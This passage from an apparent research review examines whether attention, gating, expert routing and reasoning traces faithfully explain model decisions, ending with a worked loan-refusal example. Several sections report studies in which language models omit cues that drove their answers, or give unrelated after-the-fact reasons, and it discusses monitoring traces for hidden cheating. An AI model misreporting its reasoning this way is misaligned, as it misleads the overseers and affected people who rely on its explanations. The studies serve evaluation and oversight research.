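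One value can also fit several interpretations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron in the model leads it to choose the masculine "el" in Spanish. The model is biased if the neuron responds to the profession, but not if it responds to the mention of a man. The training texts can't show which it is, because the two always occur together. Labels for experts have the same problem. An expert that receives most tokens from scientific papers might respond to their subject or to their formatting, and finding out which would require texts that have one without the other.

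Attention and routing are less reliable as explanations because both act on hidden states that already mix in information from other words. The clearest evidence is that attention explained classifiers better when they had no such mixing. Gates on input features mostly avoid this problem because they multiply a named quantity, such as rainfall. LSTM gates still have it, since they act on a memory of the whole sequence so far.

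Information can also bypass the component. The residual path carries each hidden state past both the attention heads and the experts. In GANDALF, a feature with a mask value of zero can still reach the output, and a selector can pass on the answer through its choice of features. A hint in the prompt can change the answer without passing through the reasoning trace. The recurrent classifiers are an exception, because everything about the review has to pass through the weighted sum. In those models, mixing misleads the reader instead.

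Redundancy affects all four components, mainly by distorting the tests used on them. Removing one word, feature, expert or reasoning step may change the output little even if the model used it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give a clear example for traces. They measure the importance of a step a, written after the text s, by its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

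V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original answer if it continues freely from s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once it has written a. Suppose a model is evaluating a logical expression and would get it right from any point in its trace. A step that works out part of the expression is logically required, and changing it might make the answer wrong, but its advantage is zero because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. So a step with zero advantage didn't change how likely the model was to reach its original answer, but the model may still have needed it.

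The last recurring mistake is to apply an average to a single case. Engmann and colleagues argue that people use numbers computed from observed behaviour to predict the effect of an intervention, and that they do this with attention, routing and saliency maps (heatmaps computed from gradients) alike. They cite as a precedent Adebayo and colleagues' finding that saliency maps can change little when the weights of the model they are supposed to explain are randomised.

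The comparison is right about observation and intervention, but averaging doesn't affect all these cases equally. Pruning statistics and the variable weights reported for forecasting models are averages over a corpus. An attention heatmap is computed from the text the reader wants explained, so if it fails, averaging over texts isn't why. Averages become a problem when someone defends a heatmap by pointing out that attention finds informative words across a dataset, since that may not hold for the text in question. Mention rates for reasoning traces can be misused in the same way. If a model's traces mention hints 85% of the time, the reader has reason to expect a mention, but the trace they are reading could be one of the other 15%.

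### Where traces differ from weights

An attention weight of 0.6 on "waste" is neither true nor false. Someone who says that "waste" drove the score is making a claim, and if it is wrong, the error is theirs. A reasoning trace already contains statements that can be false regardless of who reads them, such as "The hypotenuse is 16" for a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12.

The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because most sentences in a trace describe the problem rather than the model. A trace might contain the correct calculation that 30% of 24% is 7.2%. The reader adds the claim that the model found its answer by this multiplication, just as with the heatmap. Only an occasional sentence, such as one about relying on the professor's suggestion, describes the model itself.

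Traces can also omit an influence, whereas a heatmap gives every word in a review an attention weight, although a small weight can hide a word that mattered. Even a trace that mentions an influence may have no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 stories whose authors most people thought were in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting that they weren't. The cue raised agreement with that suggestion from 37% to 95%. It also reduced the share of traces containing at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, from 58% to 15%. In most of the cued traces, the answer was practically settled from the start, whether or not the text mentioned the cue.

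A model can still need its trace to work through a problem. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and loses their memory every ten seconds. Each time, they can read the board and add one word. The notes must be good enough to continue from, but they needn't record every calculation, and they may use abbreviations that nobody else understands.

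Their worked example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on, by adding products of the earlier ones. It gets 42 from

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

and writes only the 42. The earlier numbers were needed, but few people would call them an explanation of how the program got 42. The list doesn't even determine the method. A standard formula gives each Catalan number without using the earlier ones, and a program that used it could write the same list. Another program could compute two numbers per round and write only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back, so that the numbers on the board would be wrong for a human reader and perfectly usable for the program.

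These examples show what is possible, not what language models do. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human text may make models more likely to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. The whiteboard comparison is also slightly too strict, because a transformer can attend to hidden states at earlier positions as it writes, and these may contain results that never appear in the text. Levy and colleagues correctly point out that the model could recompute all these hidden states from the tokens, but a person reading the tokens can't.

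Later computation depends on the trace, so changing the trace intervenes on the model itself, not just on a description of it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted pieces of reasoning into the traces of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed answers. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models failed to disclose the influence of the most extreme insertions more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead. This counts against explanations that a model gives afterwards more than against traces, because anyone who read the altered trace would have found the inserted reasoning in it.

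### Why the readings persuade

A component trained only for accuracy will often point to sensible evidence, because accurate predictions usually depend on it. Attention in a review classifier tends to fall on words like "waste". A person would underline the same words, so a reader who sees them shaded has no obvious reason to look further. Lee and colleagues report an argument by Leavitt and Morcos that people often use attention heatmaps to build intuition, without making claims that a test could refute.

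#### Heatmaps that look better

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, separated a heatmap's appeal from its accuracy. Their model was an LSTM with attention that predicts how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", for instance, the feeling is positive and "respect" is the word that conveys it. Annotators had marked such words, and the researchers trained the attention weights to match them by using the loss

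L = L_clf + λ KL(A ‖ Â)

where L_clf is the ordinary classification loss, Â is the model's attention, and A spreads the weight evenly over the marked words. This improved the model's predictions.

Crowd workers compared heatmaps from trained and untrained attention on MPQA, a collection of annotated news text. In about 700 judgments, they found the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the untrained attention 87.9%. They preferred the trained version in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained one in 18.0%, with the rest tied.

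To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked one word at a time to find the word whose loss most lowered the model's confidence, then counted how far down the attention ranking that word was. With the trained attention on MPQA, it was about 17 words down, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the attention. A random ranking would average 50%. So the heatmaps that people found more sensible were worse than chance at locating the most influential word.

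The same training worked on a second collection, about whether one thing is good or bad for another. There the untrained attention was the misleading version, and training cut the number of words to check from more than eight to about two when the model was right. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference. Annotators marked fewer than two words per example on average in the second collection and more than four in MPQA, including words like "over" that the model may not need. Training attention to look right can therefore make it more faithful, but a reader can't tell from the heatmap whether it has.

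#### Following a trace

Traces are persuasive partly because people can follow them, or feel that they can. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can identify which steps influenced later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 traces on school mathematics problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. They switched sampling off so that chance could not cause the change.

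Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question helped. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. That option was correct on ten of those questions, compared with about six expected by chance.

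One of the questions suggests why people did so badly. In it, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the sentence that stated the distance. Without that remark, the model next wrote about what to find first. The remark evidently changed what the model wrote next, but the model might have reached the same total distance without it. The test therefore measures how well people predict how the text continues, which is narrower than knowing what the answer depended on. People's accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1, clearly better than chance, and 20.9% for Qwen-3, worse than chance, so "barely above chance" describes an average of two different results.

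Du and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring each step's effect on the final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps begin with doubt about whether there was an error. The first made no difference, while the second led to a wrong sign and raised the probability of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

One study tested whether other language models could identify the steps that mattered from the text. Only about 2% of steps mattered by the study's criterion, so guessing would score about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and measurement noise limited the best achievable score to about 0.6. Models trained for this task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers but no more than 0.10 on solutions with right ones. Part of this difference may be because wrong answers often appeared suddenly in the last step, which is easy to spot. Most of these tests used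 solutions by a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may write differently. Even so, how much a step matters depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the text doesn't show.

People don't agree about the important steps either. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. Agreement on which step led most directly to the answer was between 0.11 and 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. With the most popular format, which states a plan and then carries it out, people reported errors in 19.2% of correct solutions, compared with 7.7% for plain step-by-step text. Those percentages probably represent five and two false alarms, so they are weak evidence about the formats. People were much better at finding errors the researchers had planted when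 they read plain text, with a rate of 95.5% compared with 57.1% for the plan format.

#### Believing the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured whether traces make people accept wrong answers. They recruited people with a high-school education to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems, half of them wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation:

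| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so the figures don't support the abstract's claim that traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness. The effect of the traces is a benefit, though people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The abstract's claim fits the one-sided argument better, since that argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

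People's sense that a trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they said the trace helped, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. The two sets of ratings involve different problems and different people, so the comparison doesn't prove that finding a trace helpful made anyone's judgment worse.

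People also rated the argument written afterwards as helpful in 83.0% of cases, against 56.5% for the trace. That argument came from a different model, DeepSeek-V3, so it could not have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) likewise reports that readers found raw DeepSeek-R1 traces harder to interpret than summaries of them, and much preferred correct traces generated by an algorithm. People seem to find a polished text more convincing than the one the model actually used.

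#### Convincing other models

A trace from one model can also lead other models to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave traces from one model to four others, after deleting any explicit statement of the answer. On 100 medical calculations, the five models gave matching answers about 25% of the time without a trace and up to 66% of the time with a shared one. On a more general task, describing the rule behind some examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

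The models also agreed on wrong answers more often. GPT-OSS-20B solved 43% of the medical problems with its own traces but 26% with traces from a weaker model, OpenThinker-7B. The weakest model solved 14% on its own and 34% with traces from a stronger model.

This is further evidence against a private code, since other models could evidently use the text, but at least three of the five models are related and might share habits of expression. The result isn't evidence that the trace is faithful to the model that wrote it. A medical calculation with the last line deleted still contains most of the arithmetic, so any competent reader who follows it will reach the same number, even if it is wrong. In a survey, 15 researchers tended to give higher clarity ratings to the traces that led models to agree, but the comparison covered only four ways of producing a trace.

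## What a claim of explanation should have to show

An explanation that convinces people, or other models, can still be wrong about the model that produced it, and many users don't check. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and 44% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Several groups have proposed standards that would make such checks routine.

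### The proposed standards

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, so people can test it. They want models advertised as "inherently interpretable" to be tested in the same way as any others, so nobody could cite an attention layer as evidence that a model is interpretable. They also oppose scoring explanations against the correct answers, because an explanation has to cover a model's mistakes too.

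Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) expect no explanation to be strictly faithful, so they propose grading faithfulness by model and task, or by input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some reviews but not others. They leave open how to measure these grades. Someone affected by a single decision needs the grade for that input, which is harder to get than one for the model and task.

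Barez and colleagues set four criteria for reasoning traces:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the answer. If you can replace a statement with its negation and get the same answer, the statement was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else. Suppose the prompt for the triangle problem contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 without mentioning it. The steps in its trace were not the reason.
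- **Completeness.** The trace discloses every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness.** The steps are correct by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

Under these criteria, passing a hint test would not be enough. Barez and colleagues also treat some failures as worse than others. They call a trace actively misleading if it rationalises a planted answer, but describe one that omits a memorised shortcut as "lossy, not false" and still useful once someone has validated it.

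Joshi and colleagues want the evidence to match the causal level of the claim. They checked 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models, comparing what each method could establish with what the wording asserted. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, as when a paper found a pattern in the hidden states and wrote that the model "encodes" a concept. The researchers judged the level of each claim partly by its verb, and they accept that some of these verbs may just be convention. Under their standard, researchers also couldn't call a part *the* mechanism just because changing it changes the behavior, since another part might work equally well.

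#### Naming the result that would refute a claim

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes that every positive result should come with a control that removes the thing under test and changes as little else as possible, and that only the excess over the control should count as evidence.

In the experiment behind the proposal, the prompts said that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. This made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they chose it, three of the four models tested cited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the cue internally while writing these explanations.

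In Llama-3.2-3B, one direction in the hidden states predicted which option the cue had named, with an R² of 0.95. Removing that direction affected what the model was about to write more than removing a random direction with similar geometry did. Many papers would have stopped at that comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels. Removing this second direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect had little to do with which option the cue named.

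Failing a control only means that the claim is not established, because the model might use the cue in a way that the test can't detect. Passing one isn't conclusive either. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the intervention had changed its hidden states roughly three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other.

The same principle applies to simpler tests, including the removal of highlighted words and the hint test.

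#### Checklists and stricter rules

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist of five questions for papers on explainability. Does the paper define precisely what its explanations are for? Could an experiment refute its claims? Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its aim? Does it describe a concrete use? Does it evaluate the explanations with people in that setting, or with a validated substitute? The checklist would rule out presenting a picture as proof or naming "helps trust" as an application.

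Most papers would fail at least one of these requirements. Of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined their goal and 11% included a user study. A language model extracted these figures, and its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample.

The answers to all five questions can be yes even if a paper's explanations did badly in the tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool with a similar limitation. The tool uses a language model to check whether a written explanation provides evidence for each item on a list. It can catch a missing control, but somebody still has to judge whether the control was any good.

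Lee and colleagues require claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they rate attention as failing on all three. The rating on falsifiability seems too harsh, because experiments since 2019 have refuted many claims about attention, although nobody can refute a heatmap shown without a claim.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets the strictest rule. If a model labels something an apple because it is small and round, changing anything else, such as the background, should leave the output the same. This is a reasonable test for an explanation presented as complete, but the wrong one for a partial explanation such as "income was one of the reasons", which can be true even though debts also matter.

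### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Researchers who test the same explanation for faithfulness can reach opposite conclusions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines two common tests of an explanation that names a few input features. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the named features are removed, and sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only those features are kept.

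An example of theirs about consumer credit can show how the two come apart. A model scores applicants by their log-odds of default. Late payments add 3 to one applicant's score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) add 4, but only when they occur together. The total is 9.5 above a reference applicant with none of these problems. Here are two possible explanations, each naming two reasons:

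| Reasons named | Fall in score when both are removed | Score left when only these are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and short history | 7 | 3 |

Both tests are working correctly, but they rank the two explanations differently. The second explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing the short history also removes the joint effect. The first scores higher on sufficiency because a short history has no effect without high utilization.

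Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight such criteria in one form:

Faith(e) = A_ω [ℓ(ω)]

Here e is the explanation, ω is a comparison between the real input and an altered one, ℓ measures how well the model's response fits the explanation, and A combines these measurements, usually by averaging. The criteria differ in their choices of ω, ℓ and A. Some test whether the numbers attached to features predict changes in the model's score, while others test whether removing the features changes that score or whether keeping only those features preserves it.

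According to one analysis, the criteria all treat a faithful explanation as one that makes an accurate claim about the model's behavior, but they differ on what the explanation claims. A list of two features can mean "the score depended on these" or "these were enough to produce it", so people have to decide what the list claims before they can test it. The analysis covers only lists of features and importance scores, and only tests that alter the input, so it doesn't apply to tests that retrain the model or remove an expert.

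#### Reasons for refusing credit

The choice between these readings has legal consequences. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements this duty, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to use a particular method for choosing the reasons.

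Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that starts from a reference applicant whom the model would approve. It switches the factors to the real applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each factor causes. This splits a joint effect between the factors involved. In the example, late payments get 3, inquiries get 2.5, and short history and high utilization get 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries.

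But correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure were a mistake in the applicant's file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues consider this a flaw in the method, because one purpose of the notices is to help people correct errors and improve their applications. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't a general solution, though. If a lender applies a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor.

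Shanklin and colleagues reach a firmer conclusion about which applicant to use as the reference. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a strong applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one close to the approval line, because a refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused instead of approving. One method suggested in the official commentary also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. This part of their argument is convincing, and it applies to any explanation of a decision with a threshold.

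### Objections to the standards

No common method meets all of these standards. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods against their three requirements, and none met all of them. Barez and colleagues answer the objection that it is unfair to expect more of a model than of people, who also rationalise their decisions. They argue that in critical fields we check what people say against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and that researchers may inspect a model's hidden states but not a person's thoughts. The first reply is the strongest, because it supports checking traces without requiring them to be perfect. The last is weaker, since they admit that the most detailed methods of inspection often scale poorly.

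The standards apply to claims, so anyone can meet them by claiming less. Claiming that income is why the model refused requires an experiment, but researchers without one can still report that the income field received most of the attention.

#### Unnatural inputs

Many of the tests depend on ablation, which creates unnatural inputs, and attempts to deal with these have caused other problems. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts that researchers tried retraining, but later work found that the shape of the deleted area could itself reveal the correct class. Filling the gap with realistic content can fail too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) discusses a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. A program that fills in the background from the rest of the picture will add more snow, so the snow will look unimportant.

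*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, warns that the results of such tests also depend on how finely they divide the image, what replaces the deleted parts, and whether they track confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. Barez and colleagues raise the same problem for reasoning traces. If deleting a step leaves a trace that the model would never write, the answer may change because the text is odd, not because the step mattered.

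Ablation correctly shows what the model does with one particular replacement, but it is not a ground truth for importance. A claim based on ablation should name the replacement, hold up under other reasonable ones, and show a larger effect than removing the same amount at random. The problem is milder when the replacement produces an ordinary input, such as a loan application with a higher income, than when it produces a strange one, such as a photograph with a grey square in it.

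#### Good reasoning and accurate reporting

It makes more sense to judge a model's decision by its soundness and the explanation by the other three criteria. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's surname, and its trace gives that as the reason. The trace is accurate even though the reasoning is terrible. A regulator would especially need to see that trace, and a test that marked it down for bad reasoning would reward the model for giving a false but respectable reason. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, because the model itself may reason badly, but in the next paragraph they call all four criteria jointly necessary.

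#### Useful without being complete

A reasoning trace can help people without fully meeting any of the criteria. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches a diagnosis by matching similar cases but explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the explanation to check the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues worry that such explanations encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. That is a fair objection to presenting the explanation as the model's reasons, but an explanation presented as an argument for the diagnosis only has to be a good argument.

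Zaman and Srivastava suggest a practical standard, that a trace should have enough detail for an observer to reproduce the model's prediction. A trace that argues openly for one answer easily meets this standard, but they acknowledge that it may still omit a hint. Hase and Potts's training method includes a much better test of whether a trace gives the real reason, in which the observer predicts what the model would do with a changed input.

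### How much evidence each use needs

Some researchers would skip most of this and judge explanations by results. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others argued in 2025 for choosing measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal and seeing which methods help. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task doesn't tell you when the method will stop working. Both positions are reasonable for different uses:

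| Use | What the user relies on | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | The component points to something worth testing | Its suggestions hold up more often than random ones |
| Debugging | Changing this part will fix the fault | The fix works on new inputs, does little else, and beats a control change |
| Monitoring | Signs of a problem will usually be visible | Rates of detection and false alarms on new cases, including ones where the model has a reason to hide something |
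| Justifying a decision | The stated reason made the difference for this person | Changing it changes this decision, and no bigger reason is missing |

Raw attention weights are good enough for the first use, since a wrong suggestion wastes only the time it takes to test it. Debugging needs an intervention, and one successful intervention isn't enough. Lee and colleagues point out that changing a feature inside a model often affects several behaviors at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one.

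Using reasoning traces to monitor a model doesn't require showing that they cause its behaviour. It can be enough that they reveal, say, 90% of attempts to cheat on a task, with few false alarms. But those rates hold only for the conditions tested, and training that penalises suspicious traces could change them.

An explanation that justifies a decision to the person affected has to show the most, because being accurate on average doesn't help that person. Being faithful to the model isn't enough either. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation can describe a model's decision boundary perfectly and still be useless if it tells someone to change their age.

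### A worked example: a refused loan

Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. It gives one applicant, who earns $32,000, a risk of 24%. The lender says the model refused the loan because of the applicant's income. Applicants who are narrowly approved typically earn $45,000, so that is a sensible income to compare against.

The basic test is the same for any kind of model. The lender should change the income to $45,000, update any figure calculated from it, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and leave everything else alone. If the claim is right, the risk should fall below 20%. If it falls only to 23%, the claim is wrong, at least for that reference. The lender should also try the other factors. If changing the income brings the risk to 19% but reducing the applicant's debts to a typical level brings it to 15%, then income made a difference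 but wasn't the main reason.

The replacement value has to be chosen carefully. A program that estimated a "typical" income from the applicant's job and address might put back something close to $32,000, just as a program that filled in the background behind a wolf might put back the snow.

This test doesn't use attention, gates, routing or a trace. A lender that can run it doesn't need a heatmap to justify the refusal. Someone who offers the heatmap anyway is making a further claim, that this part of the model shows how income had its effect. That claim needs a test of its own:

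| What someone reads | Baseline | Intervention | Predicted result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: income has the largest weight | The 24% risk, with all weights and hidden states as they were | Replace the hidden state at the income field with the one from the $45,000 version | Risk falls below 20%, and further than for any other field | Risk stays above 20%, or a field with a small weight matters more |
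| Gate: income has the largest gate | The 24% risk, with all gates as they were | Replace the gated income with its value in the $45,000 version | Risk falls below 20%, and further than for any other feature | Risk stays above 20%, or a feature with a smaller gate matters more |
| Router: an expert for signs of financial strain processed the income | The experts that run in the $45,000 version | Force the model to use those experts on the original application | Risk falls below 20%, but not after swapping in other experts | The same experts run at both incomes, the swap changes little, or any swap works as well |
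| Trace: "The income is too low" | 90 refusals in 100 runs on the original application | Run the $45,000 version 100 times, with new traces | Far fewer refusals | About 90 refusals again, with a different reason in the traces |

For attention, the table assumes a model with a single attention layer over the fields of the application. In such a model, the basic test might succeed while the test of the attention weight fails. Income would then have affected the decision through the hidden states of other fields that had picked up information about it. The lender's reason would be right, but the heatmap would be poor evidence for it.

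In a model with gates, setting the income gate to zero instead can give the applicant an average income, because models often rescale their inputs so that the average is zero. That average might be $60,000, well above what the applicant needed for approval. If the gates depend on the whole application, the engineer should also run the test again and let them all readjust, because income may affect the decision by opening or closing the gate on another input.

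The routing claim is the easiest to refute. The same experts may well run for both incomes, since both versions contain the same kind of information in the same place. Income could still have caused the refusal through what those experts computed, but the choice of experts would not show it.

The trace comes from a language model that decides by writing, so the lender has to compare refusal rates rather than single answers. The test in the table checks whether income mattered. To check whether the trace left out something that mattered more, the lender has to change facts that are missing from the trace. Suppose the higher income cuts refusals from 90 to 60, but a different postcode with the original income cuts them to 10. The trace's statements about income might all be true, but a notice that cited only income would still leave out a principal reason for the refusal, which the commentary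 on Regulation B forbids.
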